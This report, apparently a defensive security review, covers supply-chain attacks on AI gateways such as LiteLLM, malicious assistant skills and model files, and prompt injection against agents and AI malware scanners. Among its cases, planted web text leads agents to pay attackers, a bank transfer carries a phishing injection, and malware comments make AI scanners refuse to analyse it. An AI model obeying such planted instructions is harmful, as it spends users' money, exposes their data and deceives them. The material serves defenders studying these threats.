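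A package runs with the permissions of whoever starts it. On a developer's laptop it can usually read saved cloud credentials, and on a server it can often read the settings that contain database passwords. A compromised gateway is worse than most compromised packages because it also holds the keys used to call the models.

Infosecurity Magazine reports that Google thinks AI coding assistants have added to the problem by speeding up development, which has probably left people less time to check what they install. This is plausible, but Google presents it as a likely effect, not a measured one.

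Installing fewer packages reduces exposure to compromised ones. On 11 May 2026, researchers found malicious versions of more than 170 packages on npm, the main repository for JavaScript, and two on PyPI, its counterpart for Python. One of the PyPI packages was the official package of the model developer Mistral. LiteLLM was unaffected because it contacts Mistral's service directly and doesn't use that package (LiteLLM, 2026).

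### From Trivy to LiteLLM in five days

The criminal group TeamPCP, which Google tracks as UNC6780, claimed responsibility for the March attacks. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the attacks to Trivy, a free tool that scans software for known security flaws. On 19 March the attackers used stolen credentials to publish a malicious version of Trivy. They also redirected nearly all the version labels of its GitHub add-on to their own code, so even projects that requested an old version by one of those labels received the malware.

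Many projects run Trivy in their build pipelines, the automatic processes that test and publish software. The malware searched the memory and files of the build machines for credentials, encrypted what it found and sent it to a domain that matched the real one except for two swapped letters. If that failed and the malware had a usable GitHub token, it created a public repository and stored the encrypted data there for the attackers to collect.

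By 20 March the attackers were spreading a worm through npm. It took publishing tokens from infected machines, found which packages each token could update, and republished those packages with a copy of itself inside. Datadog Security Labs had counted 47 infected packages by then. On 22 March the same infrastructure served a script that wiped machines set to Iranian time and language and installed a backdoor on others. The next day the attackers corrupted tools from Checkmarx, another security company.

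The attackers compromised LiteLLM next, on 24 March. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) explains that LiteLLM's build pipeline always downloaded the latest version of Trivy. All the pipeline's steps shared an environment that held permanent keys for publishing LiteLLM, so Trivy could read these keys even though it did not need them. The attackers used the keys to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI.

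In the first version, the malware ran when someone used LiteLLM's gateway component. In the second, it ran whenever Python started on the machine, even for an unrelated program. Both collected cloud credentials, passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and the settings where programs commonly keep model keys. Both also tried to spread to other machines in the same cluster and installed a program that regularly checked for further instructions.

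Three days later the attackers corrupted the package of Telnyx, a telephone service, and hid part of the malware in an audio file. The Telnyx malware encrypted stolen data with the same public key as the LiteLLM malware. This is strong evidence that one group was behind both, because an imitator who copied the public key couldn't have decrypted the stolen data.

### Discovery and removal

Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* reports that the LiteLLM malware was discovered after a bug in it used up all the memory on one user's machine. The attackers had also boasted online about a project with more than 35,000 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity. BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* describes how researchers used this clue to identify LiteLLM, though it is unclear whether the boast came before the upload. When a user reported the malware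 on GitHub, somebody flooded the discussion with irrelevant comments, which StepSecurity interprets as an attempt to make readers think the matter was settled.

PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives exact times for both March attacks. The October times in this table come from press reports.

| Malicious package | Upload to first report | First report to removal | Total time on PyPI |
|---|---|---|---|
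| LiteLLM, 24 March | 1 h 19 min | 1 h 12 min | 2 h 32 min |
| Telnyx, 27 March | 1 h 45 min | 1 h 57 min | 3 h 42 min |
| LiteLLM, 21 October | within 6 min | about 1 h 37 min | about 1 h 43 min |

Dholakia and Jaff say the March versions of LiteLLM were available for only about 40 minutes. PyPI's longer figure is more credible because PyPI removed the versions and kept the download records. Anyone who searches old logs for only those 40 minutes would miss most of the exposure.

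The six-minute figure comes from TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso*, which says that several security companies spotted the October package within that time. The companies may not have reported it to PyPI immediately, so the last row isn't strictly comparable with the other two. Even so, most of the delay in October came after somebody had recognised the malware. Faster removal could have saved more than an hour and a half, compared with six minutes at most for faster detection.

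PyPI recommends that developers refuse any package published in the last few days, a practice it calls a dependency cooldown. A three-day wait would have kept out all three packages in the table. Malware would probably still be noticed if everybody waited, because the October case suggests that security companies scan new packages whether or not customers are installing them. A more serious drawback is that the wait also delays urgent security fixes, including those for flaws in gateways, so PyPI advises developers to exempt such fixes.

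### How many victims

PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the two March versions of LiteLLM. At LiteLLM's usual rate of about 1,700 installations a minute, that is between 40% and 50% of its installations in the period, which suggests that nearly half take whatever version is newest. The download count doesn't show how many organisations the attackers reached, because one busy build pipeline can download the same package hundreds of times a day.

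A better estimate appeared in August, when the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of data stolen in the attack. It linked the archive to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung and Cisco, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). CloudSEK, another security company, found nearly the same number. A domain in the archive shows that the thieves obtained something connected with that company, though they may not have obtained a working key or used one.

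The figure of 434,000 affected software pipelines is more doubtful. It appears in an AI-generated summary, OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), and is more than three times the number of downloads. It may include repeated runs of the same pipeline or victims of the wider campaign, but it can't count only separate installations from PyPI.

### Selling the credentials, and DUSTMAKER

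TeamPCP made money from the stolen credentials through partners, which Google Threat Intelligence Group says included ransomware groups and groups that threaten to publish stolen data. Akamai reports that one ransomware group, Vect, publicly announced its partnership with TeamPCP. Google later saw TeamPCP selling credentials for AI tools to other criminals. Google hasn't named the buyers or given prices, though resellers of model access are obvious candidates.

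This division of labour makes the harm hard to trace. A company that cleaned its machines in March but kept its old keys could have suffered an extortion attack in June by a group with no visible connection to LiteLLM. Datadog Security Labs therefore advises victims to rebuild critical systems and replace every credential the malware could have reached, starting with those that can be used to publish software.

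Google's September report describes DUSTMAKER, later malware from TeamPCP that takes tokens from the memory of GitHub's build machines and uses them to publish corrupted packages that pass automated checks of their origin. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) adds that the group published altered copies of MCP servers, the programs that connect models to outside tools and data. The group also put malicious code in repositories that AI coding assistants copy.

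DUSTMAKER also plants files in the hidden folders where assistants such as Claude Code and Cursor keep their settings for a project. Google's explanation is that the files pass for the clutter that these tools normally create. A coding assistant may change its own folder many times a day, so an alert on every change would soon annoy everybody. Such folders can also contain instructions that the assistant follows, which means a planted file could in principle direct the assistant as well as hide from its owner. (Some related samples carried text meant to make AI scanners refuse to read them.)

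TeamPCP has released its malware for anyone to use, and Google expects imitators. This will make attribution harder, because finding the group's code will no longer be good evidence that the group was behind an attack.

### LiteLLM's second compromise

After March, LiteLLM switched to short-lived credentials for publishing, started signing its releases and separated the stages of its build pipeline. According to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, by October only an account tied to one office laptop could normally publish a release, although the team had extended publishing rights that week so that two engineers could send out fixes.

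On 21 October the attacker had GitHub tokens belonging to three engineers. The attacker used one to switch off protections and change the release process, another to approve the release, and the third to delete the records. The altered process fetched source code from a repository called Berri-AI instead of the genuine one, BerriAI. LiteLLM's own pipeline then built, signed and published the malicious version. This kind of signature identifies the pipeline that made a package, so it offers little protection once an attacker controls that pipeline.

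LiteLLM first suspected a recently patched flaw in its software. Two days later, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traced the attack to a master key that somebody had committed to a public repository in May. The key led the attacker to the three tokens. LiteLLM had already said that Claude Code sometimes includes a user's GitHub token in a response. A gateway that logs responses will then store the token, and LiteLLM believed that the attacker had found the tokens in the logs of its internal gateway.

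Like the March malware, the October malware ran whenever Python started, and it encrypted stolen data by the same general method. It also looked for the login files of Codex, Claude, Gemini and Cursor, and tried to copy the keys in LiteLLM's database. The resemblance is weak evidence that TeamPCP was responsible, since by then anyone could have studied or reused the group's code.

Comparing the published package with the public source code would have exposed the malware both times. In March the attackers never put malicious code in LiteLLM's main repository, and in October the official source for the release was clean. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, on Mozilla.ai's blog, treats such a mismatch as a warning sign. The check is difficult in practice because many legitimate packages contain compiled files that aren't in their source, and somebody has to rebuild those files to verify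 them.

### Add-ons for OpenClaw

OpenClaw's add-ons, called skills, give the assistant new abilities. In early February 2026 researchers at VirusTotal reported that some available skills contained hidden code for running unauthorised commands. A malicious skill can do whatever OpenClaw can do on its owner's computer, which often includes reading private files and downloading more programs. Google Threat Intelligence Group confirmed the problem but published no count of malicious skills or victims. The skills VirusTotal reported were real malicious packages, unlike the poisoned add-on that researchers staged in one of the cases MITRE analysed.

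A skill may combine program code with written instructions to the model. This makes scanning harder because ordinary antivirus software looks for harmful code. Instructions are also hard to classify, since uploading a folder may be harmful in one skill and the intended function of another. Code Insight, the VirusTotal scanner that OpenClaw's marketplace now uses, is meant to identify what a skill does, including its network connections, rather than only check for known files.

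Scanning for malicious skills won't catch every dangerous one. Google also warns about skills that aren't malicious but handle passwords carelessly, since another skill or a prompt injection can then expose those passwords. A scanner that examines a skill at publication may miss material that the skill downloads later.

### Model files that run code

A model file saved in Python's pickle format can run an attacker's command when it is loaded. A file containing only the model's weights, which are numbers, couldn't do this, but pickle can store almost any Python object. To rebuild the object, the loading program follows steps listed in the file, and these can include function calls. An attacker can add a step that calls a function for running system commands. The command runs before anyone has asked the model a question, and the model may then work normally.

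Safer formats such as safetensors store only the numbers and a description of how to arrange them. Recent versions of PyTorch, the most widely used software for training models, also restrict by default which functions a pickle file may call. These measures don't protect users who switch off the restriction to load an old file, or who agree to run code supplied with a model.

A scanner can read the steps in a pickle file without carrying them out. It can flag any function on a list of dangerous ones, but it will miss those that nobody thought to list. Flagging every function outside a list of safe ones catches more attacks, but raises false alarms on many harmless models with unusual components. Running the file in an isolated environment shows what it does there, though malware can delay its attack or stay inactive if it detects the isolation.

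The choice of method can therefore greatly change the apparent rate of malicious models. Suppose a scanner flags 1% of the files on a sharing site, and human reviewers find that one in 50 of those is an attack. Confirmed attacks then make up 0.02% of all files, and a headline that called every flagged file malicious would report 50 times that rate. Neither percentage includes attacks that the scanner missed.

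None of these scanners would detect a model whose weights an attacker has altered to make it misbehave, because its file contains no suspicious code. Finding this tampering requires testing how the model responds to inputs, and a tester may never try the one that triggers the misbehaviour.

### How much of this is specific to AI

Most of TeamPCP's campaign was an ordinary software attack that happened to reach AI companies. Telnyx sells telephone services, Trivy scans software of every kind, and the npm worm spread through whichever packages its stolen tokens could update. Snyk describes the LiteLLM attack with three techniques from MITRE's general catalogue, ATT&CK: running code when Python starts, copying credentials and deploying a container. Google Threat Intelligence Group classifies the same attack in ATLAS as an AI supply-chain compromise. Both classifications are correct, but only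 the ATLAS one would add the attack to a total of attacks on AI.

AI made more difference to what the attackers could steal. A gateway collects keys that would otherwise be spread among several programs, and its logs may contain secrets that a coding assistant has repeated. Loading a malicious pickle file has long been a danger for Python programmers, but it became more important when people began sharing millions of models.

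Fewer of the methods depend on AI. These include written instructions in a malicious skill, files that a coding assistant reads as its own settings, and altered model weights. An operator should still secure publishing keys and automatic updates first, because the attackers with thousands of documented victims exploited those.

### What could have been seen in advance

The most useful warning before the first LiteLLM attack was the attack on Trivy, about 113 hours earlier by Snyk's timeline. Any project that had run the malicious Trivy needed to replace the keys its build pipeline held, and it could check its build records to find out whether it was affected. This didn't require predicting that LiteLLM would be next. LiteLLM's publishing keys evidently still worked on 24 March. Dholakia and Jaff don't say when their team first heard about Trivy, so it isn't clear whether they heard too late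 or heard in time and didn't act.

TeamPCP also reused its methods and some of its infrastructure. It used a domain that imitated Checkmarx in the attack of 23 March and again in the LiteLLM malware a day later. Blocking that domain at once would have stopped the LiteLLM malware from fetching further programs, but not from stealing data, because Datadog Security Labs reports that the stolen data went to a new domain that imitated LiteLLM. An alert for build machines contacting any unfamiliar domain would have worked against both attacks and the one on Trivy, though it would also have raised some false alarms when developers added new services.

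Earlier cases had shown that similar attacks were likely. PyPI had analysed an attack on ultralytics, a popular computer-vision package, well before 2026. In 2025 Google Threat Intelligence Group described QUIETVAULT, malware that stole GitHub and npm tokens and posted them in public repositories. TeamPCP's malware did much the same when its first method failed. QUIETVAULT also used the AI tools on a victim's machine to search for more secrets.

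DUSTMAKER's planted files had a similar precedent. In February 2026 Microsoft (2026) described malicious projects that ran code as soon as a developer opened the project folder in the editor Visual Studio Code and agreed to trust it. Naumaan and Rubio, of the security company Proofpoint, found another attacker using the same trick on people who opened projects in Visual Studio Code or Cursor. A reader of Microsoft's report could reasonably have expected criminals to try the folders of AI assistants next, but couldn't have predicted which group would do it or when.

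Before October, LiteLLM had more specific warnings about its own systems. On 18 March, six days before the first attack, it dealt with a bug that wrote users' keys into the gateway's logs. The fault in October was different, but the March bug had shown that the logs could hold credentials and needed the same protection as a password store. The master key had been public since May, so LiteLLM had about five months to find it by searching public code, as attackers routinely do, and replace it.

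## Prompt injection in real use

Prompt injection needs only text that a model reads, so almost anybody who can publish a web page or send an email can attempt it. The attackers who corrupted LiteLLM, by contrast, had to get their code running on other people's machines. Researchers have made prompt injection work against real products, and surveys have found thousands of web pages containing injected text. There is much less evidence that an injection has caused anyone to lose money or data.

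### From planted text to an unwanted action

A language model receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and any outside text, such as a web page, as a single sequence. The software usually marks where each part begins, and developers train models to follow instructions in some parts and treat the rest only as information. But training does not guarantee this behaviour, so an instruction in a web page may still change what the model does.

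Programmers largely solved a similar problem in databases by sending the command separately from what the visitor typed. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) write in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* that many applications built on language models lack a reliable separation of this kind. Training models to resist known attacks and labelling outside text as untrusted both help to some extent, according to *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

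The security company Zscaler found an online scam that shows how an injection could lead to a payment. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a page that imitated the documentation of a Python library. The attackers pushed the page up the search results and hid instructions for AI agents in parts that people don't see.

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix an error involving this library. The agent searches the web, opens the page and adds its contents to the model's input. The hidden passage states that the agent must buy a $3 licence key to fix the error, and gives directions for paying. If the model treats this as part of its task, it calls the payment tool to send the money. The tool can't distinguish this request from a legitimate one, so the attackers receive $3 in cryptocurrency for a worthless key.

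The attackers never access the developer's computer directly, but they depend on the agent's permissions. They can't get money this way if the agent isn't allowed to spend it, and a developer who had to approve each payment might well refuse this one.

### Demonstrations on real products

*How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes an attack on an online bank's assistant. The researchers sent a customer €0.02 with an instruction to the model in the transfer's description field. When the customer asked about recent transactions, the assistant fetched the description with the rest of the record. It could then deliver a personalised phishing message inside the bank's app, where a customer has little reason to be suspicious. The attack required no malware and no access to the customer's phone.

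Other products have similar weaknesses. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July. One attack targeted Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, and another poisoned an agent's memory.

Demonstrations like these are better evidence than laboratory tests because they involve the permissions and defences of real products, but they are poor evidence of how often attacks happen. Researchers choose the target, can adjust the wording until it works and seldom publish their failures, so the number of demonstrations depends heavily on how many researchers are trying.

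### Injection text on the public web

Three surveys published in 2026 looked for injected text that somebody had already planted. Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, as did Khodayari and colleagues, while Unit 42 used its company's security records.

| Survey | Pages examined | Method of classification | Apparent aims | Success against real users' systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
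| Google | Several monthly archives of 2–3 billion pages each | Phrase search, then Gemini, then human review | Mostly pranks, guidance for AI summaries, self-promotion and deterring AI agents | None reported |
| Unit 42 | Not published | Sorting of its own detections by apparent intent | Irrelevant output 28.6%, data destruction 14.2%, getting past AI moderation 9.5% | None reported |
| Khodayari and colleagues | 1.2 billion | Search for 3,963 phrases, then semi-automated review | Disruption 58%, protecting content 27%, detecting bots 20%, data theft 0.1% | Not measured |

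The last row's percentages add up to more than 100 because one injection can have several aims.

Khodayari and colleagues give the only usable estimate of how common injected text is. They confirmed injections on 9,676 pages in Common Crawl, or about one page in 124,000. They found more through Censys and Shodan, two services that scan the internet for connected machines, bringing the total to 15,387 injections on 2,042 hosts (roughly, websites). One template, which tells the model to repeat a fixed string forever, appeared on 1,018 of the hosts, about half. Those hosts may share software or an owner, in which case the host count overstates how widely injections have spread.

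Most of the people who planted this text were probably not criminals. Site operators added 78% of it themselves, often in the technical headers that a server sends with a page and a browser never displays. The most common template is an instruction to return random numbers. Khodayari and colleagues class this as an offensive use, but they also find that the main targets are crawlers and scrapers, which copy sites automatically. A site operator may want to spoil a scraper's data without wanting to steal anything. Only 13 of the injections tried to obtain secrets or system prompts.

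Google similarly saw a small number of attempts at data theft, one of which was plainly a website author's experiment, and no significant use of the advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025. It also reports a 32% rise in the malicious category between November 2025 and February 2026, but without the underlying counts, that could be a rise from 50 cases to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600.

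Unit 42's figures sound more alarming because it grades an injection by the damage it would do if it worked. For example, it rates a hidden request to delete a database as critical even if no agent that reads the page has a database to delete. Google found similar commands to delete all of a user's files and thought they were unlikely to succeed. Unit 42's 14.2% for data destruction is therefore a share of what people wrote on web pages, not of dangerous attacks.

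In *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, Sewani, a researcher at the security company Forcepoint, describes ten live pages and concludes that every case ends with a real-world action. But the report shows only the text on the pages, not an agent obeying it. One instruction is to write a poem about corn. Another tells the model not to reveal "the flag", which is what players hunt for in hacking competitions, so that page may well be a puzzle. A third, which tells agents to send $5,000 through PayPal, is also on Unit 42's list.

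The clearest criminal case in Unit 42's report is a fraudulent advertisement for "military glasses", with invented customer comments and a fake discount. The page contained 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve it. They used invisible text, encoded text, several languages and a script that assembled the instruction after the page loaded. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked on a deployed ad checker.

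### How often models obey

Zscaler ran its own agent on the fake documentation page with 26 models, and four of them made the payment, including versions of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemini. Zscaler also found a site that impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency, and contained hidden instructions for agents to treat it as the authoritative site. Two models rated this site as legitimate, but none did when Zscaler also gave them the real site for comparison.

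Khodayari and colleagues tested a much more ordinary sample, 100 of the injections they had found. They asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them, presenting each page in four formats. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 of 5,200 trials, or 1.6%. Small models did so most often, in 8% of trials with plain text.

Plain text was the riskiest format because it removes the signs that a sentence was invisible to human readers, so the planted instruction looks to the model like one more paragraph. Many developers strip a page down to its words in this way to save space before giving it to a model. Models obeyed less often when given the full web code, but partly because the pages were too long for some of them and they produced no usable answer.

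The two tests measure different things. Zscaler counted models that fell for a scam written for agents with a task and a means of payment, while Khodayari and colleagues counted individual trials of mostly crude text against models without tools. The low figure of 1.6% is therefore little evidence of how a well-designed attack on a capable agent would fare. Detecting the injection didn't reliably protect models in those trials, since in six cases a model pointed it out and obeyed it anyway.

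### Text aimed at malware scanners

Attackers have also begun putting prompt injections in malware. Security companies increasingly use language models to read suspicious code, and a program's comments are a convenient place to put text aimed at those models. WinBuzzer's *PyPI Malware Wave Exposes Weak AI Malware Scanner Boundary* (2026) explains that JavaScript skips comments when it runs a file, while an AI scanner may read them before it reaches the malicious code.

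ITmedia reports that DUSTMAKER, the TeamPCP malware that spreads through corrupted packages, has JavaScript comments containing extreme requests meant to trigger a model's safety features. A model that refuses such a request may also refuse to analyse the rest of the file. Google Threat Intelligence Group interprets the comments as an attempt to disrupt scanners, but there is no report that it succeeded.

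Attackers other than TeamPCP have done this too. According to Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026), the company found scripts on its own platform in March 2026 that contained hidden instructions for its AI detection system. The security company ESET found a script that the Russia-aligned group UAC-0099 had used against a target in Ukraine. The script contained a comment asking for help to build a nuclear weapon.

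Putting forbidden text in a malware comment gives limited protection even when it makes an AI model refuse to analyse the file. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an analysis of similar malicious packages, which found that conventional methods, such as searching for known code patterns, still detect them. The comment helps the malware if the scanner treats a refusal as a clean result, but draws attention to it if the scanner sends the file to a human analyst, because legitimate programs rarely contain questions about nuclear weapons.

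ESET's case is better evidence of hostile use than most of the prompt-injection text on web pages, because the attackers put the comment in a script that they used on a real target. That is probably enough for MITRE's label "realized" to fit the technique, but the label wouldn't mean that the comment deceived a scanner, or that the target used an AI scanner at all.

### The search for a confirmed loss

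To confirm that an injection caused harm, an investigator needs the injected text, a record that a system in ordinary use followed it, and evidence of a resulting loss. None of the three surveys documents a case with all of this evidence, and neither do the accounts of Zscaler's, Forcepoint's and ESET's findings. Such cases may have gone unreported, because companies have little reason to publish them.

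The nearest documented loss was about 1.9 million cryptocurrency tokens, which the victim valued at $2.1 million. Exame's *ChatGPT recomenda site falso de criptomoedas* (2026) reports that he asked ChatGPT in Russian where to exchange one token for another. He says the answer linked to a site that imitated the real exchange service. He connected his wallet and approved unlimited spending, and thieves took the tokens on 12 June.

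Public blockchain records confirm the withdrawal, but the published evidence that ChatGPT supplied the link is the man's own account. Nobody has produced any injected text. The fake site may have risen in the search results by ordinary means, or the model may have got the address slightly wrong and given a domain the thieves owned. The case is therefore not a confirmed injection. It does show that influencing a chatbot's recommendation can be worth a lot of money, which is presumably why someone tried to make agents trust the fake DeBank site.

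### What defenders can collect

Injected text is the obvious thing to collect, but it may be harder to match than it first appears. Khodayari and colleagues sorted the injections they found into 363 templates, 54 of which covered 95% of the cases. But their search could only find text that resembled the phrases on its list, so injections may vary much more than these figures suggest.

An attacker can also easily change the wording. A single edit stops a file hash or an exact phrase from matching, but a model interprets a paraphrase or translation just as well. Unit 42 found text in which attackers had replaced Latin letters with identical-looking Cyrillic ones, inserted invisible characters between letters, or split a sentence among several parts of a page. A search for the original phrase misses all of these, although a model may still reconstruct the sentence.

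Looser matching produces false positives, because people who warn about injection quote the phrases attackers use. Khodayari and colleagues rejected about half of their 31,206 initial matches, and Google found that most of its early matches were educational or otherwise harmless. Unit 42's report opens with a notice telling AI agents not to obey the examples in it, so a scanner that looks for instructions to AI agents would probably flag the report.

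Checking whether people can see the text helps to distinguish attacks from quotations. It isn't enough on its own, since 37.8% of the injections in Unit 42's records were visible.

Page addresses can also serve as indicators. Of the pages that Khodayari and colleagues could find in an archive from a year earlier, two-thirds already contained an injection, so a list of these pages would stay accurate for a long time. Its value is doubtful, though, because many of the pages belong to people who only want to annoy scrapers. Criminals are more likely to abandon a domain once it appears on the list.

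The destination of the stolen money or data is probably the most useful thing to record, because an injection meant to steal something has to name a destination the attacker controls. Unit 42 published three payment links alongside its list of sites. A payment company can close the account behind a link and check whether anyone has paid into it, which could also supply the missing evidence of harm. Cryptocurrency wallets are easier to replace, and payments into one may be ambiguous. For example, the fake documentation page that Zscaler reported also tried to cheat human developers, so a $3 payment wouldn't show whether an agent or a person had sent it.

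Operators of agents can record what an agent read and what it did next, which web surveys can't do. If an agent opens an unfamiliar page and then pays a wallet that its owner has never used, that should trigger an alert, whatever words were on the page. These records are sensitive and large because they include customers' emails and documents.

### Small threat or poor detection

The surveys give some support to the view that injection is still a minor threat. Google looked at billions of pages and found that the injections were mostly pranks and experiments. Attackers who plant text on the public web have to leave it where agents can find it, so a large crawl should have a fair chance of finding it too. Criminals also have easier ways to make money, such as using a stolen key, which doesn't require manipulating a model.

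But attackers can avoid crawlers fairly easily. Khodayari and colleagues warn that a site could show its injection only to particular AI agents and serve a harmless page to everyone else. Their phrase search could also miss disguised wording and languages other than English. Common Crawl leaves out email, pages behind a login and most social media. The instruction in the €0.02 bank transfer would have existed only in the bank's records and the customer's app.

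The number of pages is also a poor measure of the possible damage. One convincing page near the top of the search results could reach every shopping agent that looks for a certain product, and could do more harm than a thousand pages that ask for random numbers. The 13 attempted thefts that Khodayari and colleagues found can't be judged serious or minor without knowing which agents read those pages and what the agents were able to do.

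The low counts are therefore decent evidence that crude, widely scattered injections on public pages were doing little visible damage when Google and Khodayari and colleagues took their samples, the latest in February 2026. They provide almost no evidence about injections sent to a chosen company by email, in a support request or in a shared document, which an attacker who wanted particular data would be more likely to use.

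Later reports suggest growing interest among criminals. The two scams Zscaler reported came to light in July, and in August *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for attacking AI agents in this way. Neither report shows how often the attacks succeed. An agent provider could find out more by randomly sampling its agents' sessions, checking what outside text each agent had read, and counting how often the agent then did something its user hadn't asked for.

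## Scanning and newly disclosed flaws as short-term warning

Attackers who want to take over a model server or an AI gateway usually have to find one first. They do this by scanning, which means sending the same small request to many internet addresses and noting which ones reply. Scans reach decoys as well as real servers, so defenders can sometimes see them before an attack. Operators also get some warning when somebody publishes a new software flaw, because attackers may need a few days to start using it. But scans and new flaws are both very common, and most lead to no attack on any particular operator.

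### How a honeypot imitates a model server

Model servers are easy to find because programs such as Ollama and LiteLLM each listen on a well-known port (a numbered channel for connections) and answer standard requests for their version, their list of models or a chat reply. Zenity Labs points out that Ollama has no built-in authentication and that LiteLLM listens for connections from anywhere by default.

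A honeypot copies this behaviour by listening on the same port, reporting a plausible version, listing some models and returning a believable answer to a chat request. It also records the sender's address, the wording and timing of each request, and technical details of the connection that can reveal which software the sender used. A simple honeypot records only what visitors send, while a more elaborate one runs the real software, including its flaws, in an isolated environment, so it can also record what an intruder does after getting in.

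Visitors tend to begin by checking that the server responds, often by sending only a greeting. They then ask which model it runs and test what it can do, such as whether it can read files. The first requests don't exploit anything, and a researcher counting exposed servers would send much the same ones as a thief.

### Telling researchers, noise and attackers apart

GreyNoise, a company that records scanning across the internet, ran honeypots imitating Ollama from October 2025 to January 2026 and captured 91,403 "attack sessions". It found two campaigns among them and judged them very differently.

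In one campaign, visitors tried to make the decoy connect to an address they chose, which is called server-side request forgery. A server that accepts such requests may also reach internal systems or send out its keys. The visitors used a public testing service to check whether the connection arrived, as security researchers routinely do. The traffic came from 62 addresses in 27 countries, but 99% of the attacks had the same technical fingerprint, so most of the visitors were probably using one tool on rented servers. GreyNoise concluded that they were probably researchers or people seeking rewards for reporting flaws, but that the scale, including 1,688 sessions in 48 hours over Christmas, suggested some were going beyond accepted practice.

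The other campaign began on 28 December. In eleven days, two addresses produced 80,469 sessions across more than 73 models, apparently in search of misconfigured proxies that would forward requests to a paid service. The messages were innocuous, such as a greeting or a question about the number of states in the United States. GreyNoise attributed this campaign to a professional attacker because both addresses had previously been used to exploit other software, across more than 200 known flaws.

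That history is decent evidence of hostile intent, although a rented server may have had several customers. The number of sessions is much weaker evidence. The sessions averaged about five a minute, which a simple script can manage, and the two addresses account for 88% of everything the honeypots recorded. A script running on two machines would therefore have produced a very large rise at New Year in a chart of attacks on model servers.

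Zenity Labs' figures have a similar problem. Its decoys imitated Ollama, LiteLLM, OpenClaw and LangServe (a program for publishing language-model applications), and ran on several cloud providers from 22 February to 3 June 2026. They received roughly 60,000 requests from 235 addresses to check whether a server was running or get its version. About 1,000 addresses retrieved the decoys' lists of models, some 31,000 times in total, and 57 addresses sent prompts asking a model to identify itself.

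One automated client sent each of eight models exactly 2,619 greetings, or about 21,000 in total. Another sent about 23,000 greetings to 31 models and tried 40 different keys. The 60,000 requests probably include these greetings, in which case two addresses sent nearly three-quarters of them. The 2,619 greetings per model average about one an hour over the whole period, which looks more like a program checking that a server is still available than a survey. Trying dozens of keys is harder to explain as research, because someone who only wants to count servers doesn't need to guess passwords.

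Zenity Labs suspects a broad malicious campaign. It cites the volume, the "absence of verified intent", and earlier flags from services such as VirusTotal, which had marked nine of the ten busiest addresses as suspicious or malicious. Not knowing the visitors' intent isn't evidence that it was malicious. The flags are better evidence, but they are partly circular, since security companies flag addresses for scanning and the busiest scanners are the most likely to be flagged.

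Comparing requests across decoys helps analysts separate indiscriminate scanning from deliberate probing. If the same request reaches decoys imitating a model server, a mail server and a home router, the sender is not targeting particular software. A request specific to LiteLLM shows that the sender has chosen the software, though not necessarily the victim. To show that an attacker had chosen one organisation, analysts would need to see the attacker treat that organisation's decoy differently from identical decoys elsewhere. Neither GreyNoise nor Zenity Labs reports this.

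### What intruders did inside Wiz's decoys

Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* follows attackers further. Its honeypots covered LiteLLM, Ollama, the database ChromaDB and several programs for building agents, including Flowise, LangChain and Langflow. Some attackers used a LiteLLM flaw that Wiz had discovered earlier in the year. When LiteLLM failed to validate a visitor's token, it gave the visitor unrestricted access. Other attackers misused a feature for testing connections to new tools. They made it install a cryptocurrency miner and then report that the test had succeeded, so that nothing seemed wrong.

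The attackers knew the software well. LiteLLM's master key wasn't stored in a file on the decoy, so they read it from the running program's memory. They also queried the gateway to find out which model it used. Wiz thinks this helped them decide whether to steal the key, use up the victim's allowance or leave.

Wiz also reports prompt injections against agents. The attackers apparently told an agent to contact an outside address, which would confirm that it could run commands, and then had it download further instructions. Successful sessions ended with mining software on the decoy. This would add significantly to the scarce evidence of harmful injection in real use, but Wiz doesn't have the injected text and reconstructed it from records of the programs that ran. An ordinary flaw that lets attackers run commands could leave similar records.

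Wiz gives no total of attacks or of attacking addresses, so its study shows what attackers do but not how often. Honeypots can't count the real servers that are open to attack. Wiz reports that 90% of cloud environments run self-hosted AI software, but that figure doesn't measure exposure either, because it includes systems that nobody can reach from outside.

### From a scan to a break-in

GreyNoise says the New Year visitors were building a list of targets, but it doesn't report any later attacks on those targets. Zenity Labs says none of the activity it recorded amounts to a complete attack.

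Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* provides better evidence, drawn from nearly 10,000 attack attempts on a worldwide network of decoys. One visitor accidentally routed a programming agent's session through a decoy, exposing a scanner for public LiteLLM gateways and the scanner's results. Another group used a decoy as a backup model service after exhausting its paid credits. A third directed an autonomous hacking agent through a decoy against a French online shop and told it to continue for more than 2,000 steps without asking permission. All three were using servers that they or somebody else had found, much as Pillar Security says suppliers of the resale market silver.inc do. But the servers were decoys, and Zenity doesn't say how long before each session they were scanned.

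The clearest case on a real system comes from Microsoft's *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (August 2026), in which Gund and Maniath describe intrusions into three AI systems. One of these ran RAGFlow, which retrieves documents for a model to use. An outsider made the RAGFlow server contact a testing service of the kind that GreyNoise's visitors had used. Several days later, somebody ran code inside the same server and altered the application to send them a copy of each new model key that a user entered.

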